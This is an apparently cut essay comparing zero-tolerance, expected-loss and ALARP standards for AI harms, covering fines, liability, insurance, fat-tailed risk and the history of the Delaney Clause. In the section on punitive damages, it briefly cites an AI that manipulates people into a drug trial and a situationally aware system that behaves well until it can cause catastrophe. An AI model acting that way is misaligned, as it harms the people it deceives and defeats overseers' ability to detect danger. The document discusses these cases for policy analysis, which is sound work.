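# Zero-tolerance versus expected-loss standards for governing AI harms

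## Three standards for how much harm is allowed

A harm standard is a legal rule for how much harm an activity may cause. Regulators of food, drugs, factories and power stations rely on three main types. Zero tolerance forbids every instance of a harm. A risk target limits the probability of the harm or its expected size. The third type, which British safety specialists call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

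Governments and companies now have to choose among these standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and the same system can pass one standard and fail another. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to name thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the companies could state these thresholds as estimates of risk, as abilities of the model or in other terms.

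### Zero tolerance, risk targets and ALARP

Under zero tolerance, any single instance of a specified harm, act or substance is a violation, however rare. Inspectors can therefore enforce the rule by confirming one instance, without estimating risk. For example, if a pesticide has a zero tolerance under the *Zero tolerances* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, none of it may remain on a raw crop when the grower offers the crop for shipment. Officials may set a zero tolerance because the chemical causes cancer in test animals or because nobody has reliably determined a safe level, so a zero doesn't always mean the risk is known to be large. The Delaney Clause, which prohibits food additives that cause cancer, is another US zero-tolerance rule.

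A risk target sets a ceiling on the probability or expected loss of a specified harm over a stated period. Expected loss is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes. A plant with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $1 million fire and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $50 million explosion has an expected loss of $10,000 plus $50,000, or $60,000 a year. But if the law caps only the probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people or more, an accident that kills a million counts the same as one that kills 1,000.

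The scope of a target matters as much as its number. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which Koessler and colleagues note left the total almost unchanged. For AI, they suggest that a target might limit how much a system raises the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. This would limit marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a stated baseline. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The choice of baseline is contentious, because if each company may count its competitors' future systems as part of the background, each can use their recklessness to excuse its own.

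Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base most decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards. Some experts also speak of red lines, which *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined for the experts it surveyed as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The 166 participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify any threshold and that governments should be able to enforce it.

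ALARP presumes that a company will adopt a safety measure unless it shows that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, meaning that the cost far exceeds it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, gives its staff two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. An ordinary cost-benefit test requires a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, whereas ALARP can require a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits.

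How far a safety measure's cost can exceed its benefit before a company may refuse it depends on how large the risk is to begin with. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous sites, uses the ratio of the cost per death prevented to the value officials place on preventing a death. If the risks are already close to negligible, a company can refuse a measure only if the ratio is at least 1, and possibly at least 2. At the border of what HSE considers unacceptable, the ratio must be at least 10. Inspectors use judgment between those points. Usually, though, they compare the company's precautions with recognised good practice instead of calculating the ratio. A new technology may have no good practice to compare with, in which case the company and the inspector have to argue from first principles.

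### Three classes of harm

Catastrophic harm means rare losses on a mass scale. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with AI help, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Everyday harm is frequent but limited and occurs in ordinary use, such as when an AI system gives wrong advice about a medicine or unfairly rejects a job applicant. These classes can overlap. A terrorist who used an AI system to make a biological weapon would commit misuse and might cause a catastrophe.

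Each class of harm makes the standards hard to apply for a different reason. Koessler and colleagues have little incident data on catastrophes, so estimates rest on models and expert judgment. The rate of misuse depends on the system and on how many malicious people there are and how capable they are. Everyday harms produce plenty of data, but many have no obvious price. The law professor Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify and works poorly on the rest. For example, an expected-loss ceiling for hiring software needs a figure for the cost of a discriminatory rejection, and choosing that figure is a political decision.

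### Zero risk, zero tolerance, zero detected and bans

Zero risk means that the probability of harm is exactly zero. HSE tells its staff that the only way to eliminate an activity's risk is to stop the activity. The food scientists Zwietering, Garre and colleagues take the same view in *All food processes have a residual risk*, where they define residual risk as the risk that remains even after a company has put a fully compliant safety system in place. They add that the risk per serving of most foods is virtually zero, but the number of cases across a whole population can still be large (quoted in Penn State Food Safety, 2021, a university blog).

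Zero tolerance, by contrast, is a rule that can apply whether the risk is large or tiny. In the United States, a company must recall any ready-to-eat food that tests positive for *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can cause serious illness. This applies even to foods such as sunflower seeds, where the health risk is extremely low, according to *Challenges and opportunities for risk‐ and systems‐based control of Listeria monocytogenes*.

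"Zero detected" means that a search found nothing. Under one EU sampling plan in *The European Union One Health 2020 Zoonoses Report*, a laboratory tests 25 grams from each of ten units in a batch of food, and the batch fails if the laboratory finds *Listeria* in any of them. Suppose that 5% of the units in a batch would test positive. The chance that all ten samples test negative is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so most such batches pass. The result also depends on the detection limit, the smallest amount or rate of a harm that an inspection method can find. Food Safety Magazine's *Chasing zero in chemical contaminant analysis* explains that regulators typically set "zero" for a chemical contaminant at the current detection limit. A more sensitive instrument can therefore make a food unlawful even though the food has not changed.

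A ban on a product or act applies before any harm occurs, and even if none would. Britain outlawed the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because workplaces could hardly control exposure to it; HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes such bans as relatively few. An inspector only has to find the chemical, not a case of cancer. The pesticide rule is narrower, since a farmer may spray the pesticide as long as none remains at shipment. For AI, a legislature could ban chatbots from giving medical advice, or it could allow the advice and treat every death from it as a violation. Kaminski stresses how different these choices are. Risk regulation typically assumes that people will use a technology despite its harms, and regulators then try to fix it, while a ban allows for the possibility that nobody should use it at all.

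### One assistant under three standards

Suppose an AI assistant holds 1 billion conversations a year and causes a death in 1 of every 10 million, or 100 deaths a year. Under a zero-tolerance rule against deaths, the regulator finds 100 violations if it can trace the deaths.

Under an expected-loss target, the regulator must put a dollar value on each death. At $10 million a death, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the assistant would pass under a ceiling of $1.5 billion but fail under one of $800 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets a comparable value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, which would raise the expected loss to $1.42 billion.

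Under ALARP the total matters less than the options for reducing it. Suppose engineers propose three filters, each with a yearly cost.

| Filter | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented | Cost divided by $10 million | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $200 million | 40 | $5 million | 0.5 | Adopt | Required |
| Enhanced | $300 million | 10 | $30 million | 3 | Reject | Depends on the level of risk |
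| Maximal | $5 billion | 10 | $500 million | 50 | Reject | Not required |

The basic filter reduces deaths to 60 and the expected loss to $600 million. A company with an $800 million ceiling could install it and add no further safeguards. Under zero tolerance, the same company would still have 60 violations and would probably have to withdraw the product.

ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can disagree about the enhanced filter, because ALARP also considers how the risk is spread among users. If the 100 deaths a year occur among 100 million people who hold ten conversations each, a user's chance of death is 1 in a million a year. HSE uses that figure as the guideline below which a risk is broadly acceptable, so the company might well be excused from installing a filter that costs three times its benefit. If the same 100 deaths occur among 1 million heavy users who hold 1,000 conversations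 each, each user's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's limit for risks that society imposes on members of the public. At that level the company would have to install the filter.

HSE's framework combines the standards. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons, and ALARP applies below that limit. The framework has an upper limit because weighing costs and benefits alone puts no upper bound on risk.

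### What a clean test can prove

All of this assumes that the regulator knows the rate of harm. Before release, the regulator has only test results, and often nothing went wrong in the tests.

If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For the assistant, p is 1 in 10 million, so a test of 1 million conversations has a 90% chance of ending without a death, even though the system will go on to kill 100 people a year. That chance is still 37% with 10 million conversations, and it falls to 5% only at about 30 million.

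Statisticians reverse this to find which failure rates a clean result leaves possible. They set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives an exact limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* shows for small medical trials. This limit is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with n clean trials at that confidence level. Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n, an approximation known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples above 30 and addressed it to surgeons who reported no complications. At n = 30 the exact limit is 9.5%, and the rule gives 10%.

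Under this rule, an AI system that completes 10,000 test conversations without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures over 1 billion conversations. The real rate may be far lower. Drug-safety specialists use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appear only after a medicine is on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

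The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and 10,000 rewordings of one question are not. Testers also have to recognise failures, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers of drug trials that report no adverse events to ask how thorough the search was. If a test catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### A second system with the same expected toll

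Another hypothetical system, a biology model, has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, the same as the assistant's. Should the law treat the two alike?

An expected-loss ceiling would treat the two systems alike, because each has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Under zero tolerance for deaths, the assistant breaks the law about twice a week, while the biology model has a 99.9% chance of going a century without a violation. If the biology model did cause a catastrophe, the company would owe $100 trillion at $10 million a death, which no company could pay. Legislators who want zero tolerance to constrain such a system have to apply it to something that happens before the deaths, such as supplying instructions for a pathogen.

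British practice treats the two differently. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgments about gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", so the owner of the biology model would have to spend more per expected death prevented. HSE also proposes that an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warns against applying that figure to very different risks, so this is only a rough comparison, but if the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in a billion a year for 10 million deaths. The biology model's risk is 10,000 times that limit.

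The case for equal treatment is that every death counts the same. If a regulator demands ten times as much spending per expected death from the biology model as from the assistant, the same money saves fewer lives on average. HSE replies that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely. More data will not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

A better reason to separate the two systems, even for someone who counts every expected death equally, is that the regulator can check the assistant's figure within a year by counting but cannot practically check the biology model's. By the rule of three, ruling out a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance by observation would take about 300,000 years of operation without an accident. The biology model's figure must therefore come from a risk model, and HSE cautions that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong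 by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and the regulator could not detect the mistake from the operating record. Where uncertainty is large or the consequences are very severe, HSE tells inspectors that companies should adopt any measure that looks reasonable on its face.

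## What decision theory and the economics of law imply

Economists who study accidents usually want to minimize the sum of the cost of precautions and the remaining expected loss. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, writes this sum as x + p(x)L, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss if one happens. The sum is lowest when the last dollar of care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. By that measure, the AI assistant's owner should install the basic filter but not the enhanced one.

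### The case for minimising expected loss

This goal has a practical justification when accidents are frequent and independent. An assistant with an expected toll of 100 deaths a year will almost certainly kill between 900 and 1,100 people in a decade. A regulator who ranks safety measures by expected deaths prevented per dollar will therefore save nearly as many lives as possible. The regulator has no such assurance with the biology model, because nobody will ever observe its average toll.

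Decision theory can justify an expected-loss standard even for single events. A person whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. One condition is continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who drive to a shop for milk act consistently with this condition, since they accept a tiny chance of death for a small benefit. A legislator who refuses any probability of catastrophe, however small and whatever the benefit, violates continuity. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, makes this criticism of the strictest forms of precaution, which allow no trade-offs against some values.

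But expected loss is only the special case of expected utility in which badness rises in proportion to the toll. A society can, without inconsistency, count 10 million simultaneous deaths as more than 10 million times as bad as one death, perhaps because the survivors would also lose their hospitals and food supply. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give worst-case outcomes more weight. Decision theory permits that, as well as HSE's stricter treatment of accidents that kill many people, but it does not permit giving any outcome infinite weight.

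### When a fixed rule beats case-by-case balancing

A regulator can aim to reduce expected loss without writing expected loss into the law. Lawyers distinguish rules, which officials spell out in advance, from open-ended standards such as "take reasonable care", which a court interprets after the event. In this narrower sense of "standard", zero tolerance is a rule and ALARP is mostly a standard. A risk target looks like a rule, but nobody can tell whether a company has complied without estimating the risk.

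*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose a rule for medical chatbots costs $5 million to write and $1,000 per case to apply, while a cost-benefit standard costs nothing to write but $50,000 per case to apply. The rule is cheaper after about 100 cases. Everyday harms will quickly produce that many. Although catastrophes never will, the law has to govern what companies do before one happens, because a court that weighs costs and benefits after 10 million deaths is too late to help.

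Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires. But clear rules fit individual cases poorly. For example, a ban on medical advice from chatbots would stop life-saving advice as well as deadly advice.

Rules also give companies less to gain from misleading regulators. A company knows its own costs better than the regulator does, and under ALARP it gains by exaggerating them. If the assistant's owner persuades the inspector that the enhanced filter costs $1.2 billion a year instead of $300 million, the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 3 to 12, and the owner can refuse the filter even at the border of unacceptable risk. The owner would gain nothing from exaggerating under a rule that required the filter regardless of cost.

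Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998) explains that strict liability is also easier to prove, because the authority only has to establish the harm. If liability depends on fault, the authority must also work out how the company should have behaved and whether it did. Fault-based rules, like ALARP, also give a company that has taken every required precaution no reason to limit how much of the activity it carries on, because it pays nothing for the harm that remains. If the assistant's owner has installed the required filters and use then grows tenfold, deaths may grow tenfold without the company paying anything for them. A ceiling on total expected loss would eventually stop that growth.

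### How large a fine has to be

A company will commit a forbidden act if its gain g is greater than p × f, where f is the fine and p is the probability of having to pay it. If the act causes harm h, society is better off without it whenever g is less than h. The company's choice matches society's interest when p × f = h, so the optimal fine is f = h/p, the harm divided by the chance of being caught. If an act causes $10 million of harm and has a 10% chance of being detected, the fine should be $100 million. Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who described it in 1789.

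If the legislature sets the fine at $10 million instead, the expected fine is only $1 million, so the ban works in practice as a $1 million price. A company that gains $3 million from the act will go ahead, and society will lose $7 million on balance.

A company can treat even the optimal fine as a price and pay it when prevention would cost more. Suppose the law forbids the assistant to cause any death, regulators trace every death, and the fine is $10 million per death. The company will install the basic filter and then, if the product is profitable enough, pay $600 million a year in fines for the remaining 60 deaths, because preventing more of them would cost $30 million each. This zero-tolerance rule produces the same filters as an ordinary cost-benefit test. If regulators trace only one death in ten, the fine must be $100 million per traced death to have the same effect. The fine would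 have to exceed $5 billion to make the maximal filter worth buying. A legislature that wants the rule to work as a prohibition therefore needs very large fines or the power to shut the product down.

Court errors weaken the incentive further. If courts wrongly clear a share e₁ of the guilty companies that come before them and wrongly convict a share e₂ of the innocent ones, a violation raises a company's expected fine by only (1 − e₁ − e₂) × p × f, instead of p × f. With e₁ at 20% and e₂ at 10%, the $100 million fine has to rise to about $143 million to keep the same deterrent effect. Wrongful convictions matter because a company that may be fined even if it obeys the law gains less by obeying.

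Cooter observes in *Expressive Law and Economics* that economists treat a legal sanction like a market price. But people who have internalised a norm also suffer a psychological penalty for breaking it, which a small fine might remove. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) for parents who came at least ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those six centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force, and stayed high after the centres dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

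The finding may not generalise. In an online survey about a similar situation, reported in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019), fines reduced the lateness that respondents expected of themselves. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than real pick-up times, but six day-care centres are also a small sample, and neither study involved companies. A company that cares only about profit will break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected fine, so the argument about weak fines doesn't depend on the psychology.

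### When the company cannot pay

Regulators can save money on inspections by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, but only until the fine exceeds what an offender can pay. Shavell calls a party that cannot pay its full liability "judgment proof". Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

Suppose that a company with $2 trillion in assets owns the biology model. A catastrophe would cause a $100 trillion loss, so liability can make the company bear at most 2% of it. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected liability is $20 million. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about expected profit minimises x + p(x)y, where x is its spending on safety, p(x) is the probability of a catastrophe and y is its assets. It therefore stops spending on safety at the point where one more dollar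 would still prevent $50 of expected loss. Near the border of unacceptable risk, by contrast, HSE may expect a company to spend as much as $10 to prevent $1 of loss.

Negligence gives a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, provided that the court knows which safeguards to require. Suppose that a company's expected liability bill is $20 million a year, and that a safeguard costing $15 million a year would halve the risk. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the bill by only $10 million, so the company refuses it. Under a negligence rule that requires the safeguard, installing it removes the whole $20 million, so the company complies. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that courts know which safeguards to require. In his account, US courts deciding negligence cases consider whether a developer skipped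 well-established precautions, not whether it should have released the system at all. For advanced AI, the established precautions may not be good enough.

Compulsory insurance is another remedy. Shavell shows that a fully insured company takes the efficient level of care if insurers can observe its precautions and adjust the premium. If they cannot, it takes no care, because the insurer pays for everything. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, is optimistic in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* about insuring the leading AI developers against catastrophes, but only if the government requires the insurance and encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual to provide it. However, no private insurer could pay $100 trillion, so the insurer would be judgment proof too. Requiring each developer to hold enough assets for the worst case would amount to a ban, since nobody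 has that much.

The problem is more manageable if the law penalises dangerous acts before any harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of causing a $10 million spill. An expected penalty of $10 million for a spill and one of $1 million for using the tank deter the owner equally, but the owner is more likely to have $1 million. The owner of the biology model could likewise pay $1 billion a year for running the risk, though it could never pay $100 trillion afterwards. But setting a penalty for the act requires estimating the expected harm, which is harder than measuring harm that has already occurred.

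Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a charge of this kind. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts that includes the developers. The survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, a method designed to make honesty the best strategy. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout contrasts this with the indemnity fees that the US government charged nuclear plants. Those depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not reduce them.

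### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would keep the courts in charge but let them act on warning signs. He proposes strict liability for harms from advanced AI, plus punitive damages when a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similarly deceptive system might have done far worse.

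How well the proposal works depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. For the biology model, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe means one near miss a century. Damages of $100 billion each time would make the company bear the full $1 billion expected annual loss, and the company could pay them. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages for each near miss would have to be $10 trillion, five times the company's assets.

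Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive awards only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Bankruptcy is arguably one way to escape it, which supports Weil's case. However, Weil would punish a company for a catastrophe that never happened rather than for one it concealed.

Trout raises four objections. The proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Near misses that reliably indicate larger risks may be hard to find. Courts would probably estimate those risks inconsistently, and developers might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safety. Weil himself describes a more serious difficulty. A system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something catastrophic, so the most dangerous systems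 could produce the fewest near misses. If warning signs prove rare, Weil says, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

Another dispute is whether to cap liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends strict but limited liability for AI developers, as with nuclear power, partly so that insurers can cover the risk. It defends the limit on the grounds that insolvency already imposes one. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

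### Fat tails

Every remedy that charges for risk needs an estimate of expected loss, and for catastrophes, outcomes nobody has seen may dominate that estimate. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman formalized this worry in the dismal theorem, with climate change as his main case. He assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people's consumption C falls towards zero. In the usual formula, this value is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people with half the consumption.

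Weitzman then showed that if people have to infer the range of possible outcomes from limited data, the distribution can have a "fat tail", meaning that as outcomes get worse, their probability shrinks more slowly than the value of a dollar grows. The expected value of a dollar saved for the future is then infinite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a usable answer only if the analyst limits how bad the worst outcome can be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit.

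William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, but societies do not treat asteroid risk that way. If the worst outcome is finitely bad, the expected loss is finite too.

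Nordhaus's reply gets rid of the infinity, but a finite estimate can still depend heavily on a parameter that is hard to measure. Suppose the chance that an AI system's accidents kill at least N people in a year is 1/N^a, up to a world population of 8 billion. If a is 1.1, the expected toll is about 10 deaths a year. If a is 0.9, it is about 89. An expected-loss ceiling of 50 deaths a year would therefore permit the first system and forbid the second. Yet the chance of 10 or more deaths in a year is 8% for the first and 13% for the second, and a regulator with one observation a year would need more than a century to tell them apart reliably.

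### Worst-case reasoning and the risks of precaution

One response to such fragile estimates is to do without probabilities. Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends this rule only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, one option has a far worse worst case than the others, and avoiding that option does not sacrifice a great deal. Outside those conditions, maximin is hard to defend, since it would forbid a very valuable activity because of a remote possibility.

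Versions of the precautionary principle range from weak to strict. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Kaivanto classes this as weak precaution because costs still count. The strictest version he discusses would forbid an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. No finite number of damage-free tests can show that, because the upper confidence bound on the probability of damage never reaches zero.

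Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution is that it can forbid every option, including regulation itself. Suppose the biology model also helps scientists design vaccines, which reduces by 1 in 50,000 the yearly chance of a natural pandemic that would kill 10 million people. Allowing the model and forbidding it then both risk 10 million deaths, so maximin ranks them equally.

An expected-loss standard can guide this decision if the numbers are right. Forbidding the model leads to 200 expected deaths a year, valued at $2 billion, while allowing it leads to 100, valued at $1 billion. Kaivanto compares the error of wrongly forbidding a technology with that of wrongly allowing it. If the science can't help distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, his analysis implies that the regulator should forbid the technology when the expected loss from wrongly forbidding it is smaller than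 that from wrongly allowing it. Here the loss from forbidding is twice as large, so the regulator should allow the model. But if the model's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the loss from allowing it rises to $10 billion, five times the loss from forbidding it, and the regulator should forbid it.

In Kaivanto's model, the regulator should wait and monitor when the science is informative and the ratio is not extreme. He suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. A sandbox suits the assistant, which can do only limited damage in a month with a few thousand users. A sandbox suits the biology model only if the regulator can keep a dangerous result from leaving it.

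### Which assumptions favour each standard

Zero tolerance works best for an act that has little legitimate value and that inspectors can easily prove, such as supplying instructions for a pathogen. The penalty also has to exceed what the company expects to gain from the act. If the same rule covered every death from an assistant's medical advice, the company would either treat the penalty as a business expense or withdraw a useful product.

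For the assistant, the economics favour an expected-loss target, since regulators can count the deaths and the company can pay for them. ALARP becomes more attractive if society wants more safety than an ordinary cost-benefit test requires, or if nobody can agree on a ceiling. It relies on inspectors who can check a company's cost figures, and it does little to limit how widely the company offers the product.

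The biology model implies obligations that apply before any harm, because liability afterwards would cover so little of the loss. Whether these should be charges or bans depends largely on how well anyone can estimate the risk. In the vaccine example, the right decision changes once the yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds 2 in 100,000, only twice the original estimate. A regulator who cannot estimate the chance that closely has no sound basis for setting a charge. The argument for a ban then rests on Sunstein's conditions, including that the ban not sacrifice too much.

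## The absolute ban on cancer-causing food additives

Since 1958, the Delaney Clause has barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose and however useful the additive. Congress extended the ban to colours in 1960 and to animal drugs in 1968. It replaced the ban for pesticides in 1996, but the rest is still in force.

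### Why Congress allowed no safe dose

James Delaney, a New York congressman, proposed the clause after leading a two-year House inquiry into chemicals in food. The FDA opposed it as unnecessary, and the House committee left it out of the bill it published in July 1958. Delaney persuaded the committee to add it about two weeks later, according to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987). The FDA's parent department dropped its objection, saying that mentioning cancer might "allay any lingering apprehension". Only one congressman openly opposed the clause, which he thought would be "impossible to administer".

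Arthur Flemming, who headed the department, made a stronger case in 1960, when Congress was considering rules for colour additives. A federal appeals court quoted his testimony at length in *Public Citizen v. Young* (D.C. Cir. 1987). Flemming said scientists could establish whether a substance caused cancer in test animals, but nobody could tell him how to establish a safe dose. He concluded that officials should use their full judgment in deciding whether a substance caused cancer, but had no basis for judging what dose was safe. If scientists later found a sound way to set safe doses, the department would ask Congress for permission to use it.

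Toxicologists can test only a limited number of animals, so they give them much higher doses than people receive. By the rule of three, even if 50 rats stay free of tumours at the human dose, the true cancer risk could be as high as 6%. Ruling out a risk above 1 in a million would take about 3 million rats. Estimating the risk at low doses therefore means extrapolating from high ones, and in 1960 Flemming did not trust the extrapolation.

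Not knowing a substance's safe dose is a good reason to ban it only if people can easily do without it, which is also one of Sunstein's conditions for worst-case reasoning. Legislators believed that people could easily do without food colours. Delaney told a hearing that colours had no value except "so-called eye appeal". But Congress thought farmers needed pesticides, and a 1954 law required officials to weigh the risks of pesticide residues on raw crops against the need for an adequate food supply.

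Later research supported only part of Flemming's premise. The clause bans both chemicals that initiate tumours and chemicals that only promote them. The D.C. Circuit noted that by 1987 the evidence suggested a safe threshold exists for promoters but not for initiators.

### How "no residue" became a number

The ban also applied to animal feed. Some farmers gave livestock diethylstilbestrol (DES), a carcinogenic drug that quickly leaves the animal's body. In 1962 Congress exempted such drugs if they did not harm the animal and if "no residue" would be found in its meat, milk or eggs by an FDA-approved method. Representative Leonor Sullivan warned that better tests would later detect residues that existing tests missed. The government had already spent $10 million removing chickens from the market after finding residues of a drug it had considered safe, as the Justice Department's Office of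 Legal Counsel recounted in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). The House rejected her amendment to delete the exemption.

The FDA found that it could never conclude that food contained no trace of a drug. In 1987 it therefore defined "no residue" as a residue too small to matter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987) keeps most of the calculation, which has four steps:

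1. From animal tests, the FDA estimates the concentration in the whole diet that would give the test animals a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 1 million. Suppose this is 1 part per billion.
2. The FDA adjusts for how much of the diet could contain the drug. If treated meat makes up a fifth of what people eat and nothing else contains the drug, the meat may contain 5 parts per billion.
3. Because a drug can break down into many compounds, the FDA picks one for laboratories to measure, called the marker residue. Suppose that meat with 5 parts per billion of carcinogenic residue contains 1 part per billion of the marker. The company must then supply a test that can reliably find the marker at that concentration.
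4. The farmer has to stop giving the drug long enough before slaughter for the residue to fall to the permitted level.

Under the 1987 definition, meat with 0.8 parts per billion of the marker had "no residue" even if a laboratory had measured that amount. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, rejected this definition in 1995. It concluded that the exemption from the ban does not apply if an approved method finds any residue. But it also concluded that the FDA may reject a method too insensitive to find a significant risk, and need not adopt the most sensitive method available.

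The FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) put this opinion into effect. "No residue" now means that the marker is below the detection limit of the approved method, and that limit can be no higher than the concentration calculated in step 3. In the example, a company could submit a test with a detection limit of 1 part per billion or 0.25. If the residue halves every day, the more sensitive test would make farmers who use the drug wait two days longer, so the company has a reason to submit the least sensitive test that qualifies. If it does, the result is nearly the same as under the old definition, as the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in a footnote. The law still prohibits any detectable residue, but a risk target of 1 in a million determines how sensitive the test must be.

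Likewise, the strictness of a law banning AI models "found" to have a dangerous ability would depend largely on who chose the test and how good it was.

Carbadox, a drug for pigs, was still on sale 22 years after doubts arose about the test meant to show that it met the zero-residue rule. The FDA established the test, a method for detecting residues, in 1998. According to Food Safety Magazine, evidence emerged in 2003 that the method might miss carcinogenic residues, and in 2005 the FDA asked the manufacturer, Phibro, for more data. The FDA revoked the method in *Phibro Animal Health Corp.; Carbadox in Medicated Swine Feed* (2023) and at the same time proposed to withdraw the drug because it no longer had an approved method. Phibro asked for a hearing. In November 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained that carbadox was still on the market.

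### The one-in-a-million exemption

By the 1980s the FDA was more confident in its estimates of low-dose risk, and it tried to use them to soften the ban on colours. Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, two cosmetic dyes, had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists estimated that the lifetime risk to people was at most 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. At these worst-case rates, if all 240 million Americans had used both dyes for life, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers, and there would have been roughly a 1% chance of the orange dye causing a single cancer.

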